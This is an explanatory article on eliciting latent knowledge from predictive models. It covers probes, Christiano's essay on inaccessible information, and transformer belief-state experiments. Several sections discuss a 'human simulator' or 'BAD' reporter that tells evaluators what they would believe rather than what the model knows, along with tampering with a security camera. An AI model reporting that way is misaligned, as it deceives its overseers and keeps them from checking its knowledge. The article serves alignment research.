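# Latent knowledge in predictive models, and how to make a model report it

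## What a predictor learns and what it is never asked to say

In machine learning, latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not output. For example, a network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from a weather station's readings may come to compute something close to the hours of sunshine at the station, because sunshine affects temperature. No instrument there records sunshine, and the network outputs only a temperature. The hours of sunshine are a latent fact, meaning that people who use the forecast cannot observe them directly but do observe their effects.

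Researchers call getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on aligning powerful AI systems with human intentions. The report's motivating example is a network trained to predict what a security camera will show. If somebody is about to tamper with the camera, a good predictor has to take the tampering into account to get the footage right, but the footage it predicts may look normal. People who judge plans by their predicted footage would then approve a plan that involves tampering. It would be better to ask the predictor about the tampering, but its training has given it no means of answering.

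### How a network learns to predict

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) writes it as f_θ(x) → y, where x is the input, y the output and θ the parameters. The network is made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers in the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero (Donner, Geary and colleagues, *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, 2026). If two incoming numbers are 0.5 and 2, the weights 3 and −1, and the bias 1, the sum is 0.5, which the unit passes on. The numbers that the units pass on are the network's activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

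In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each position in the text carries a long list of activations, and every layer adds its results to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this running total the residual stream in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. Researchers looking for hidden facts in a language model usually search the residual stream.

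Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a predicted quantity such as a temperature, the loss is often the square of the difference between the output and the true value, as in the worked example of *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025). For a predicted word, it is larger the less probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter w, the training program calculates how fast the loss L would rise if w rose, and moves w a little the other way:

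w_new = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 3, so an input of 2 gives an output of 6. If the right answer was 10, the squared-error loss is 16 and its slope with respect to the weight is −16. With η at 0.05, the weight moves to 3.8, the output becomes 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Real training adjusts all the parameters at once and repeats this over very many examples, usually a small random sample at a time (hence "stochastic" gradient descent).

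A predictor is easy to train this way because the recording already contains the right answers, whether these are the next video frame, the next move in a game or the next word of a document. The loss compares only the output with the recording. It doesn't specify what the layers in between should compute, and training keeps whatever computations help to lower it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard example of an image network, whose first layers may detect edges and simple shapes and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, though no programmer wrote a rule for either. The weather network could learn to represent sunshine in the same way. But no term in the loss rewards a sentence about sunshine, and that network doesn't output words. A language model does, but it achieves a low loss by writing what the text's author wrote, whether or not it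 is true.

One way to add the missing answers is fine-tuning, which means running more gradient descent on an already trained network with a smaller set of data and a new target. Christiano and colleagues imagine giving the predictor a second "head", an extra output part that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. They call it the reporter. In their baseline scheme, people provide its training answers, but they can label only the situations they understand.

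### Latent for whom

Whether a fact is latent depends on the observer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs that include the decisions of an agent (a person or an AI system) and whose arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Variables with such an arrow are observable for that decision, and all others are latent.

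Their historical example is Neptune. The planet is too faint for the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. At that stage, Neptune was a latent variable in astronomers' models of the solar system. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position, and it became observable for him. In the diagram, the telescope adds one arrow into Galle's decision. Neptune itself had not changed, and it remained latent for astronomers without a telescope.

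An AI system can make better guesses than its questioners because, like Galle, it has an input they lack. It can also do so with the same inputs. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera picture and LiDAR readings (distances measured with laser pulses) to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but cannot make sense of the cloud of LiDAR points. The size and shape of the objects ahead are latent for both of them, but the drone's guesses may still be much better. So "latent" in ELK has to mean latent for whoever asks the questions, which the ARC report had not made explicit.

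This definition limits training, because developers can reward an answer only on the basis of something they observe. If they don't measure the sunshine, their feedback can at best depend on what they infer about it from the other readings. More instruments would make more facts observable, as the telescope did, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable.

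Suppose a thin cable hangs in front of a drone and the operator cannot see it. The drone's network may or may not represent the cable, meaning that something in its activations differs depending on whether a cable is there. If it does, a further computation must translate those activations into the words "there is a cable ahead". The operator also needs a way to check the answer, which is difficult because they cannot see the cable.

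The check is hard because a correct answer may have the wrong source. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is the case, from honesty, which is saying what one's own model of the world makes most probable. A reporter can be right about the cable because it passes on what the predictor represents (a direct translator) or because it imitates what a person would conclude from the same pictures (a human simulator). The two give different answers only where a person would be wrong. To partly address this problem, experimenters act as if they didn't know a fact that they can look up. They keep it out of the questions and labels they give the model, then compare the model's answers with the truth. It is debatable how far success in these experiments carries over to facts that nobody can look up.

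### Reading a quantity from the activations

For the matter of representation, the usual instrument is the probe. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains the idea, researchers train a separate classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. The simplest kind is linear:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, W and b are the probe's learned numbers, and g turns the result into an estimate or a set of probabilities. Training the probe does not change the model. To probe the weather network for sunshine, a researcher would borrow a sunshine recorder for a year, save the network's activations each day, fit W and b on some of the days, and test the estimate on the rest. Training a probe therefore requires somebody to observe the latent fact for a while.

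If the estimates are good, the activations contain information about sunshine, but this does not show that the network uses that information in its forecast. Barez and colleagues give several reasons. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, as a probe for parts of speech might detect how common a word is. Or the probe may be powerful enough to compute the answer from other information in the activations, even though the model never did.

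Networks can retain information that their task does not require, even in very small experiments. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained on an artificial task whose inputs also contained a randomly distributed property irrelevant to the task. Probes still recovered the property well above chance. When the experimenters shrank the networks, task performance held steady but the probes became less accurate, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain features of their input that they do not need. Language models have a great deal of capacity. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), work with probes has shown that the residual stream contains information well beyond what the model's next-word prediction reveals.

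Researchers can partly correct for an over-powerful probe by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. The difference is the probe's selectivity. A score of 90 per cent on sunshine means very little if the probe also scores 85 per cent on random labels. Barez and colleagues also advise using the simplest probe that works. Neither method helps with leftover information, which really is in the activations. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that a property is absent, since the property may be there in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

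A language model can give a wrong answer even when the right one can be read from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a model that had to output one of about fifty candidate values. On the trials where it chose the wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right one 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. The paper describes the right value as "present but not used". That description is fair, but the probe's success does not show that the model "really believed" the right value, because the model computed its wrong output from the same final-layer activations.

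Finding out whether a model uses the information a probe reads requires changing the representation and checking whether the output changes, as researchers did with a network that plays the board game Othello. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this for a probe that reads truth and falsehood in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They asked the model to judge simple factual statements "True" or "False", but instructed it to answer incorrectly. They split its activations at one layer into about 16,000 features and ranked the features twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Two features were in the top sixteen of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed.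 Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with figures of 12 per cent for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe's own. The flips went almost entirely from "True" to "False" and did not make the model more accurate. These results come from one probe at one layer of one model. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that the features a probe relies on most need not be those the model relies on, and that nobody can distinguish the two using the probe's weights alone.

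### When a model knew better

Christiano and colleagues look for cases in which a proposed training scheme would fail. They count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model knew better, since an ignorant model has no knowledge to elicit. To identify such failures, they needed stronger evidence than the presence of the information somewhere in the model. An appendix to their report therefore lists seven features of a situation that, in their words, "together strongly suggest" that the model knew a better answer than the one it gave.

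The first four of the seven conditions ensure that the question is clear. It concerns something definite in the real world, its two rival answers are far apart, people roughly understand the observable effects of the thing in question, and the model understands how people use the words. The fifth is that the hidden fact affects the loss, so the best prediction would be different if the fact were different. The last two are that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation lowers the model's loss, both in general and on the input in question.

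Suppose the drone's network predicts the next few seconds of camera footage. The operator asks whether anything is in the way, and the reporter answers no. The network nevertheless predicts that the picture will jolt in two seconds, and it does, because the drone hits the cable. Whether there is a cable ahead is a clear question, and the cable affects the loss because hitting it changes the footage. If some internal quantity also rises whenever a cable is near, and the network predicts jolts correctly because of that rise, it is natural to say that the network knew about the cable and the reporter failed to report it.

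A probe can establish only about half of this standard's condition on internals. It can show that a feature correlates with the cable, but whether the feature improves the prediction is a causal question that reading activations cannot settle. The random property in the artificial task does not meet the standard, however well a probe recovers it, because it had no bearing on the task and so representing it could not have lowered the loss.

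ARC offers the list as strong signs of knowledge and declines to call it a definition. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that every case of knowledge has all seven features, and they admit that they cannot say how to test for them in an arbitrary model. They also allow that a case might have all seven and still leave one feeling that the model did not really know, and they write that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They argue that the failures they had found so far were too blatant for the definition to matter, and that a dispute over whether a model "really" knew would be a sign of progress. This argument is reasonable for a programme that looks for clear failures, but it works less well for people who want to certify a particular model as honest, because they have to decide the doubtful cases.

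The list also works only if something in the model corresponds to the cable. A network might predict the jolt from millions of small regularities in the LiDAR points, and only an enormously complicated function of its internal quantities might match what people mean by "cable". ARC calls this ontology mismatch and treats it as a central difficulty. Friedl and colleagues set it aside by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

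## Predicting what Alice says without describing what she thinks

Paul Christiano described the problem in a June 2020 essay on what he called inaccessible information, eighteen months before he co-wrote the ELK report. His main example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Her thoughts are latent, like the hours of sunshine at the weather station. A very good model may represent them in some detail, because they affect what she says, but still have no way to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?"

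### Two routes to an answer

Christiano calls information accessible if developers can get it in either of two ways. The first is to check it directly, using other accessible information if necessary. For example, anyone can check what Alice says, and an experimenter can check, at least statistically, what she would do under conditions the experimenter can create.

The other route is transfer, where the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers some uncheckable ones correctly. Christiano counts those answers as accessible too. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next year, if the simplest way to predict a day is a physical simulation that can run for longer. He calls such transfer "kind of dicey" and does not know whether it would work for long-term predictions.

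He expects it to fail for Alice's thoughts. A simulation produces next year's events in the same form as tomorrow's, but a representation of Alice's thoughts does not come with a description in English. Developers would need what he calls "some additional machinery" to translate the representation into English. The predictor may already do nearly all the work of finding the answer but still lack this translation step.

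Christiano lists pairs of questions that differ in this way, among them:

| Developers can check | Developers cannot easily check |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What she is thinking |
| The figures on a financial statement | How much money its owner really has |
| Whether someone is coughing | What their immune system is doing |
| How senators will vote | What they have agreed among themselves |
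| What a computer's screen shows | Whether an intruder controls the computer |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a component has hidden damage |

People mostly care about the right-hand column. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company would use up whatever it could not measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

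Readers of the essay raised two objections to the definition. One pointed out that the simplest model might transfer by answering every uncheckable question falsely. Christiano replied that information such as the weight of Neptune counts as accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it correctly. The reader then noted that developers who cannot tell correct from incorrect transfer gain little from this. Another reader doubted that there is always a single right answer to what Alice is thinking. If there isn't, an honest model has to choose a useful description, and the translation step is harder to define. Hidden damage in a component is a simpler case because it is a definite physical state.

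### The translation step in numbers

Suppose one part in ten is damaged. At each check, a damaged part vibrates with probability 0.6 and a sound part with probability 0.1, whatever happened at earlier checks. A predictor sees the record of vibrations and forecasts the probability that the part will vibrate at the next check. Before the first check, its forecast should be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

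Now the part vibrates once. Bayes' rule gives the probability b that it is damaged, and from b follows the forecast p of another vibration:

b = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4

p = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

A second vibration would raise b to 0.8 and p to 0.50. In general p = 0.1 + 0.5b, which gives

b = (p − 0.1) / 0.5

Someone who doesn't know this mapping might read a forecast of 0.30 as a 30 per cent chance of damage, when it corresponds to a 40 per cent chance. The mapping is a simple example of the translation step. The predictor needs b, or something equivalent, but it doesn't need the mapping.

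The early forecasts do not even determine the mapping. In another factory, half of the parts might be damaged, with damaged parts vibrating at a rate of 0.3 and sound parts never vibrating. The forecast there is also 0.15 at first and 0.30 after one vibration, but a single vibration proves that the part is damaged. The two factories' forecasts differ only from the third check onwards. With long records of many parts, an analyst could work out the rates for each factory from the vibrations alone, but could not tell whether the parts that vibrate more are damaged or just badly mounted unless somebody opened a few of them.

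The network could also store the logarithm of the odds of damage instead of b, adding 1.79 for each vibration and subtracting 0.81 for each quiet check. After one vibration the stored number would be −0.41, which yields the same forecast. *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (2026) proves that, in predictive models of vehicles, a reversible change of the internal coordinates leaves the forecasts unchanged if the rest of the model compensates for it. It also proves that a perfect predictor may merge situations that have identical futures. If cracked parts and parts with worn bearings both vibrated at a rate of 0.6, the factory's predictor could merge them without losing accuracy, and no translation could then recover the difference.

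*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the conditions under which a translation is guaranteed to exist between two agents that make the same predictions. The conditions apply to a hidden variable that one agent uses to explain the connection between two sets of observations. The two sets must be independent of each other once the variable's value is known, and each set alone must be enough to determine that value. A variable that meets both conditions is a function of any hidden variable with which the other agent fully explains the same connection, and no other variable carries this guarantee. One of the paper's examples is the temperature of a gas, which can be measured in any small region.

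Damage fails the second condition if each set is a single check, because one vibration is not enough to tell whether the part is damaged. With fifty checks in each set, a damaged part vibrates about thirty times per set and a sound one about five times, so the condition almost holds. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, the agents must still work out which words refer to which variables.

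### M, M* and BAD

Christiano compares three policies that a trained model might follow. Two of them are M, which answers only checkable questions, and M*, which uses the same knowledge and also explains latent facts. M* consists of M and a translation step, so it is more complex than M. Developers who want M* therefore need a training objective on which M does worse than M*.

Such an objective is easy to find, because M does not produce believable stories about Alice's thoughts. Developers can reward correct answers to the questions they can check and plausible, consistent answers to the rest. Christiano writes their scoring rule as a loss L(x, y), where x is the input and y the answer. But the developers have to calculate L from things they can observe, so an answer's score is a checkable fact that M's machinery can predict. This makes possible a third policy, which he calls BAD, that always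 gives the answer with the lowest predicted loss. Instead of answering "Is Alice happy?", it answers "Which answer about Alice's happiness will the trainer score best?" The ELK report later used the name "human simulator" for much the same failure.

Suppose the factory's inspectors never open the parts, and they call a part damaged as soon as it has vibrated once. If they supply the training answers, BAD will answer "damaged" after one vibration, whereas M* would answer that the part is probably sound.

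BAD may also be the simpler policy. It needs only a short instruction to swap one question for another, and it can reuse everything the model has learned about people. *Introduction to inaccessible information* explains that the honest policy probably needs a further "translation mechanism" and therefore a longer description. In the factory this mechanism is two constants, which could easily be simpler than a model of the inspectors. The argument is stronger for a question like the state of alliances in a senate, where the translation may be long and a model trained on human behaviour can already predict what a questioner will believe.

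BAD does worse than M* while the model is too weak to predict its trainers, but Christiano expects this disadvantage to disappear by the time models reach human level. BAD tells the truth on questions that the trainers can check, and it scores better than M* when the truth looks wrong to them. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of Bob, who refuses ice cream every third day. If a model uses this pattern to correctly predict a refusal on a day that happens to be cold, "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days" is a more convincing explanation than the true one. If the trainers never make such mistakes, M* and BAD score equally well, and the trainers may have little control over which one they get.

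Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of this for agents that perform optimally under every change in their environment. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that can be learned, every such agent gives the answers the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that favours no optimal agent over another may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others with the same score, so the theorem does not determine which policy they would favour. Christiano's simplicity argument is a reason to expect BAD, though he calls the argument informal and hopes that one of its gaps leads to a solution.

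He suggests several places to look:

- BAD first has to work out what is true and then decide what to say, so honest answers might take less computation. Training could reward that saving, but a general preference for cheap computation would probably make models less capable. One reader also doubted that the saving is large, since an honest model must still choose which true statements to make, and how precisely.
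- Weak models may answer straightforwardly. If a change to BAD would be abrupt, developers might use each version of a model to help check the next.
- Even a crude understanding of a model's internal workings might distinguish the two policies.
- If two models had to give matching answers without communicating, the truth might be the easiest thing for them to agree on. Christiano thinks this particular scheme is unlikely to work.
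- Developers could keep a model from learning enough about its training to follow BAD. He distrusts any safeguard that depends on a capable model's ignorance of its own situation.

### Flint's case for looking inside

Alex Flint drew a more radical conclusion in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020). He imagines a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics, where researchers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and it predicts future positions very accurately. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are the most compact way to predict the planets, an assumption that later experiments tested. But nobody can extract the laws from its weights, and researchers who don't know the laws can reward only descriptions that are short and sound plausible.

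Flint thinks this counts against the usual method of machine learning as a whole. Developers define a large set of possible programs, choose a way to score them and search for one that scores well. He compares this to a chopstick factory in which one department makes sticks of all shapes and another returns only a score for each. The method works when a good result is easy to recognise, but it is not easy to recognise honesty about facts that people cannot check. Developers therefore have to look inside the model to confirm that it searches for an explanation and reports the one it finds. Flint would also like engineers to design more of an AI system from first principles, as they do with aeroplanes and microwave ovens.

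Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields is a reason for hope. But he answered that in AI, search was doing much better than design, and there were no competitive designs to imitate. He was more optimistic about AI systems doing the designing in the future. In the meantime, he wanted to prepare for the possibility that powerful AI would come from search, and he would turn to design if making search safe looked hopeless enough.

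Christiano and Flint disagree less about inspection than about search, since Christiano's own list includes understanding a model's internals. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues support Flint on inspection, because they apply to training methods that cannot distinguish between agents that behave equally well, and evidence from inside the model could tell those agents apart. Design would not remove the need for inspection. As one commenter told Flint, even if designers understand every part of a system, it becomes partly opaque once it has learned from a book. Flint accepted this and said he wanted the basic architecture to be designed, and that it could then use search internally.

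### Models that have read about thoughts

Christiano assumes that a model can predict the checkable facts without a translation step, which is only partly true of language models. Their training text includes diaries, interviews and novels, in which people describe thoughts. To predict the words after "Alice secretly believed that", a model has to express something about Alice's mind in English.

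This ability can extend to facts that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict distances between well-known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres from each place, added noise to the distances and included no questions about what the places were. The fine-tuned models then answered such questions correctly, for example by identifying City 50337 as Paris, more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. In a task closer to the vibrating parts, models trained on single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, although learning the bias required combining more than a hundred flips.

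Transfer succeeded in these cases, but the method was unreliable. In a task with hidden mathematical functions, the models failed to learn some of the functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the experimenters compared them. The hidden facts were also easy to put into words, since pretraining had already taught the models to write about Paris and biased coins, but not about things for which people have no words.

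Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a mathematical reason to expect hidden facts in a language model's activations. They treat a text as the product of hidden concepts, such as its topic or its author's mood. Under certain conditions, they prove, a model trained to predict the next word represents a text x approximately as

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + constant

Here p(c | x) lists the probability of every possible combination of concepts given the text, and A is a matrix. This resembles the network that stores the log odds of damage. The model's beliefs about the concepts shape its activations, but a reader who does not know A cannot read those beliefs directly from the activations. The approximation also holds only when the text and its next word almost determine the concepts, so it is least informative about facts the text leaves in doubt.

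Even a fluent answer about Alice's thoughts is a prediction of what somebody would write. Suppose Alice disliked a dinner party but always sends polite letters. The best prediction of her thank-you letter says she enjoyed the evening, even if the model represents her dislike. Her diary might be more candid, but people deceive themselves in diaries too. The reliability of a predicted report therefore depends on the person whose words the model predicts. Fine-tuning on human ratings changes the target from what Alice would write to what raters approve of, which brings back the choice between M* and BAD.

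### Asking for a revealing observation

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what people could safely do with a predictor if nobody solves ELK. They propose using it only for predictions and choosing the conditions carefully. The user supplies an observation, and the predictor infers which hidden states of the world would probably have produced it and what else one would observe. For instance, if somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very likely already there yesterday. One could ask what Alice would write to a close friend instead of asking what she thinks. In the factory, one could ask what a technician would report after opening the part.

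If technicians never made mistakes, a predictor trained on their reports as well as the vibrations would put the probability of a damage report after one vibration at 0.4, and the user would not need the mapping from p to b. But if technicians missed a quarter of all damage and never raised a false alarm, the predicted probability would be 0.30, and the user would need to know their error rate to recover the 0.4.

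Hubinger and colleagues trace this limit to the predictor's "camera", their metaphor for what, in a language model's case, is the whole procedure that collects its training text. The user can condition on what the camera would record, but not directly on a fact. In the ELK report's example of a diamond in a vault, the user can specify that the camera shows a diamond but not that the diamond is there. If the training data could not have included any observation that would reveal a fact, this method cannot recover that fact.

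The conditions can also mislead the predictor. A document titled as the definitive textbook on AI alignment might be a serious work or an April Fools' joke. More observations can help, such as reviews of the textbook or a reliable record of where and when it appeared. Very unlikely conditions are more dangerous, because the most probable explanation for them may be one the user did not intend. A brilliant chess game from 1990 was probably played by humans, while one from 2022 probably involved a computer. Similarly, a predictor asked for research far beyond what people normally produce may predict the output of another AI system, possibly one trying to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the method to fail for anything beyond the abilities of any conceivable human society. Predictions can also influence what they predict, as when a forecast of falling share prices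 makes investors sell.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conditions a language model on who will evaluate its answers. During training, the model learns to answer under different levels of oversight, from weak to strong. In use, it is conditioned on an ideal evaluator, which is meant to make it draw on knowledge that weaker evaluators could not have checked. But no ideal evaluator is available to supply training examples, so the model has to extrapolate from the weaker ones.

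## A transformer that tracks the hidden state of a simple random process

To forecast vibrations, the factory's predictor needed the probability of damage or something equivalent to it. For certain random processes, mathematicians can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor has to track. Researchers can then train a network on the output of such a process and look for the calculated quantity in the network's activations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this with a transformer, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

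### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov process is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. One example from Shai and colleagues is a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, as in 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. Its states are S0 (about to emit 0), S1 (about to emit 1) and SR (about to emit a random bit).

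Somebody who knows these rules but starts watching partway through does not know which state the process is in. Their belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the symbols so far. To update it they need a matrix T(x) for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. With the states in the order S0, S1, SR, the rows are:

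T(0): (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (1/2, 0, 0)

T(1): (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1/2, 0, 0)

When symbol x appears, the observer multiplies the belief η by T(x) and divides by the sum of the entries, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

η_new = η T(x) / sum of η T(x)

Suppose the observer starts with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees a 1. The multiplication gives (1/6, 0, 1/3), whose sum is 1/2, so the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). The process has just left either S1 or SR, and S1 is twice as likely because it always emits a 1, while SR does so half the time. If a 0 follows, the multiplication gives (1/3, 1/3, 0), whose sum is 2/3, and the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0). Each sum is also the probability that the observer should have given to that symbol before seeing it. After a third symbol, the observer would know the state, since a 0 would put the process in S1 and a 1 would put it in SR.

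A network trained on such sequences must therefore learn the rules of the process, which stay the same throughout, and work out the current state anew for each sequence.

### The fractal in the activations

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the current state's most likely symbol with probability 0.85, or each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. Any state can produce any symbol, so an observer who sees only the symbols never becomes certain of the state.

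Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy, shifted towards one corner. The nine possible pairs of symbols produce nine still smaller copies, and so on. The ideal beliefs for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

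Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences, without ever giving it a state or a belief. They then fed it every possible sequence up to its limit of ten symbols and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream. They also calculated the ideal belief for each sequence and used linear regression to fit a probe that predicts this belief from those numbers. When plotted, the probe's predictions formed the fractal.

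A regression with 64 inputs can, to some extent, force points into a desired shape, so the researchers ran several checks. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the data reproduced the pattern on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The pattern was blurred early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

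The fractal is less surprising than it looks, because in Mess3 the three next-symbol probabilities determine the belief exactly. Any network with the right output must therefore have computed the belief in some form. The experiment does show that this form is simple enough that a linear map can recover the belief from it.

### Information that the next symbol does not require

Different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same forecast of the next symbol. In the process with the random bit, an observer who has seen 1 and then 0 holds the belief (1/2, 1/2, 0), while one who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that the state is SR. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. But the first observer should give a 1/4 chance that the symbol after that is 0, while the second should be certain that it is.

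To find out whether a transformer keeps such distinctions, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. They decoded beliefs from the activations and measured the distances between them. These distances closely matched those between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched those between next-symbol forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The network thus has a modest form of latent knowledge, because it holds information about the hidden state that is absent from its current output but useful for later predictions.

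The regression succeeded only when the experimenters joined the activations of all layers into one long list. It failed on each layer alone, including the final one. The experimenters explain that a network can discard a distinction before the output if the distinction doesn't affect the next symbol. Someone who probed only the final layer would have wrongly concluded that the network lacked the information.

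A recurrent network, which carries everything it remembers forward in one internal state, provably needs this information to make the best possible predictions. The proof does not directly apply to a transformer, which can look back at earlier positions, so it is not obvious that a transformer should keep the information. A transformer also does not need to represent the beliefs in a form that a linear map can read, since someone has built one by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without doing so.

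### Changing the belief as well as reading it

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs that their regression reads. Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on the same trained Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They picked a target belief, used the probe to calculate the matching change in the activations, and made that change. Then they compared the network's forecast with that of an ideal observer with the target belief.

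Changing the belief with an ordinary regression, the kind used in 2024, hardly moved the forecast. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. Its error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times larger, and its picture of the fractal was visibly distorted. But when it was used to change the belief, the error in the resulting forecast was about 110 times smaller.

The reason lies in how a regression chooses its weights. For each independent direction in the activations, the weight is

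w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the size of the penalty, n is the number of examples, and an ordinary regression has λ = 0. Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, and another hardly varies at all, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. An ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.1 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights become about 0.1 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held more than 90 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and the network's output barely depended on it.

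So the network does use something like a belief state, but apparently a rougher one than the famous picture suggests. Testing the probe on new sequences would not have revealed this, because the ordinary probe was also very accurate on those. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues found a similar contrast when they probed Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, for the birth years of well-known people. They recommend choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best. That requires knowing what the model should output for each value of the hidden fact, which is easy for Mess3 but may be hard in other cases.

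*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 compute their beliefs. Bayes' rule works through the symbols one at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions, handles them all at once. The paper found that attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. In one network, each step further back multiplied a symbol's weight by about 0.55, as the paper's equations predicted. The units after the attention step then turned the sum into something close to the ideal belief.

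More training brings the transformer's beliefs closer to the exact ones, up to a point. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 Mess3 transformers for ten times as many steps as in the original experiment, and the probe's error kept falling along with the prediction loss. In one network trained for a hundred times as many steps, the error later rose and began to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact beliefs, so it may settle on a nearby approximation.

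### Several processes at once, and ordinary text

Real data depend on many hidden variables. If five processes have three states each, a belief about all their combinations takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers, but a separate belief about each process takes only 10 in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five processes of roughly this kind, merged into one stream of 432 different symbols. Although nothing in the stream showed that it had five sources, the activations ended up varying in only about 10 dimensions, with a separate set of directions for each process. Even when the processes depended on one another, so that separate beliefs lost some information, the networks learned separate beliefs first and added further dimensions later. If large models do the same, a reporter could read a belief about one fact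 without decoding everything else, though it might miss how the facts are connected.

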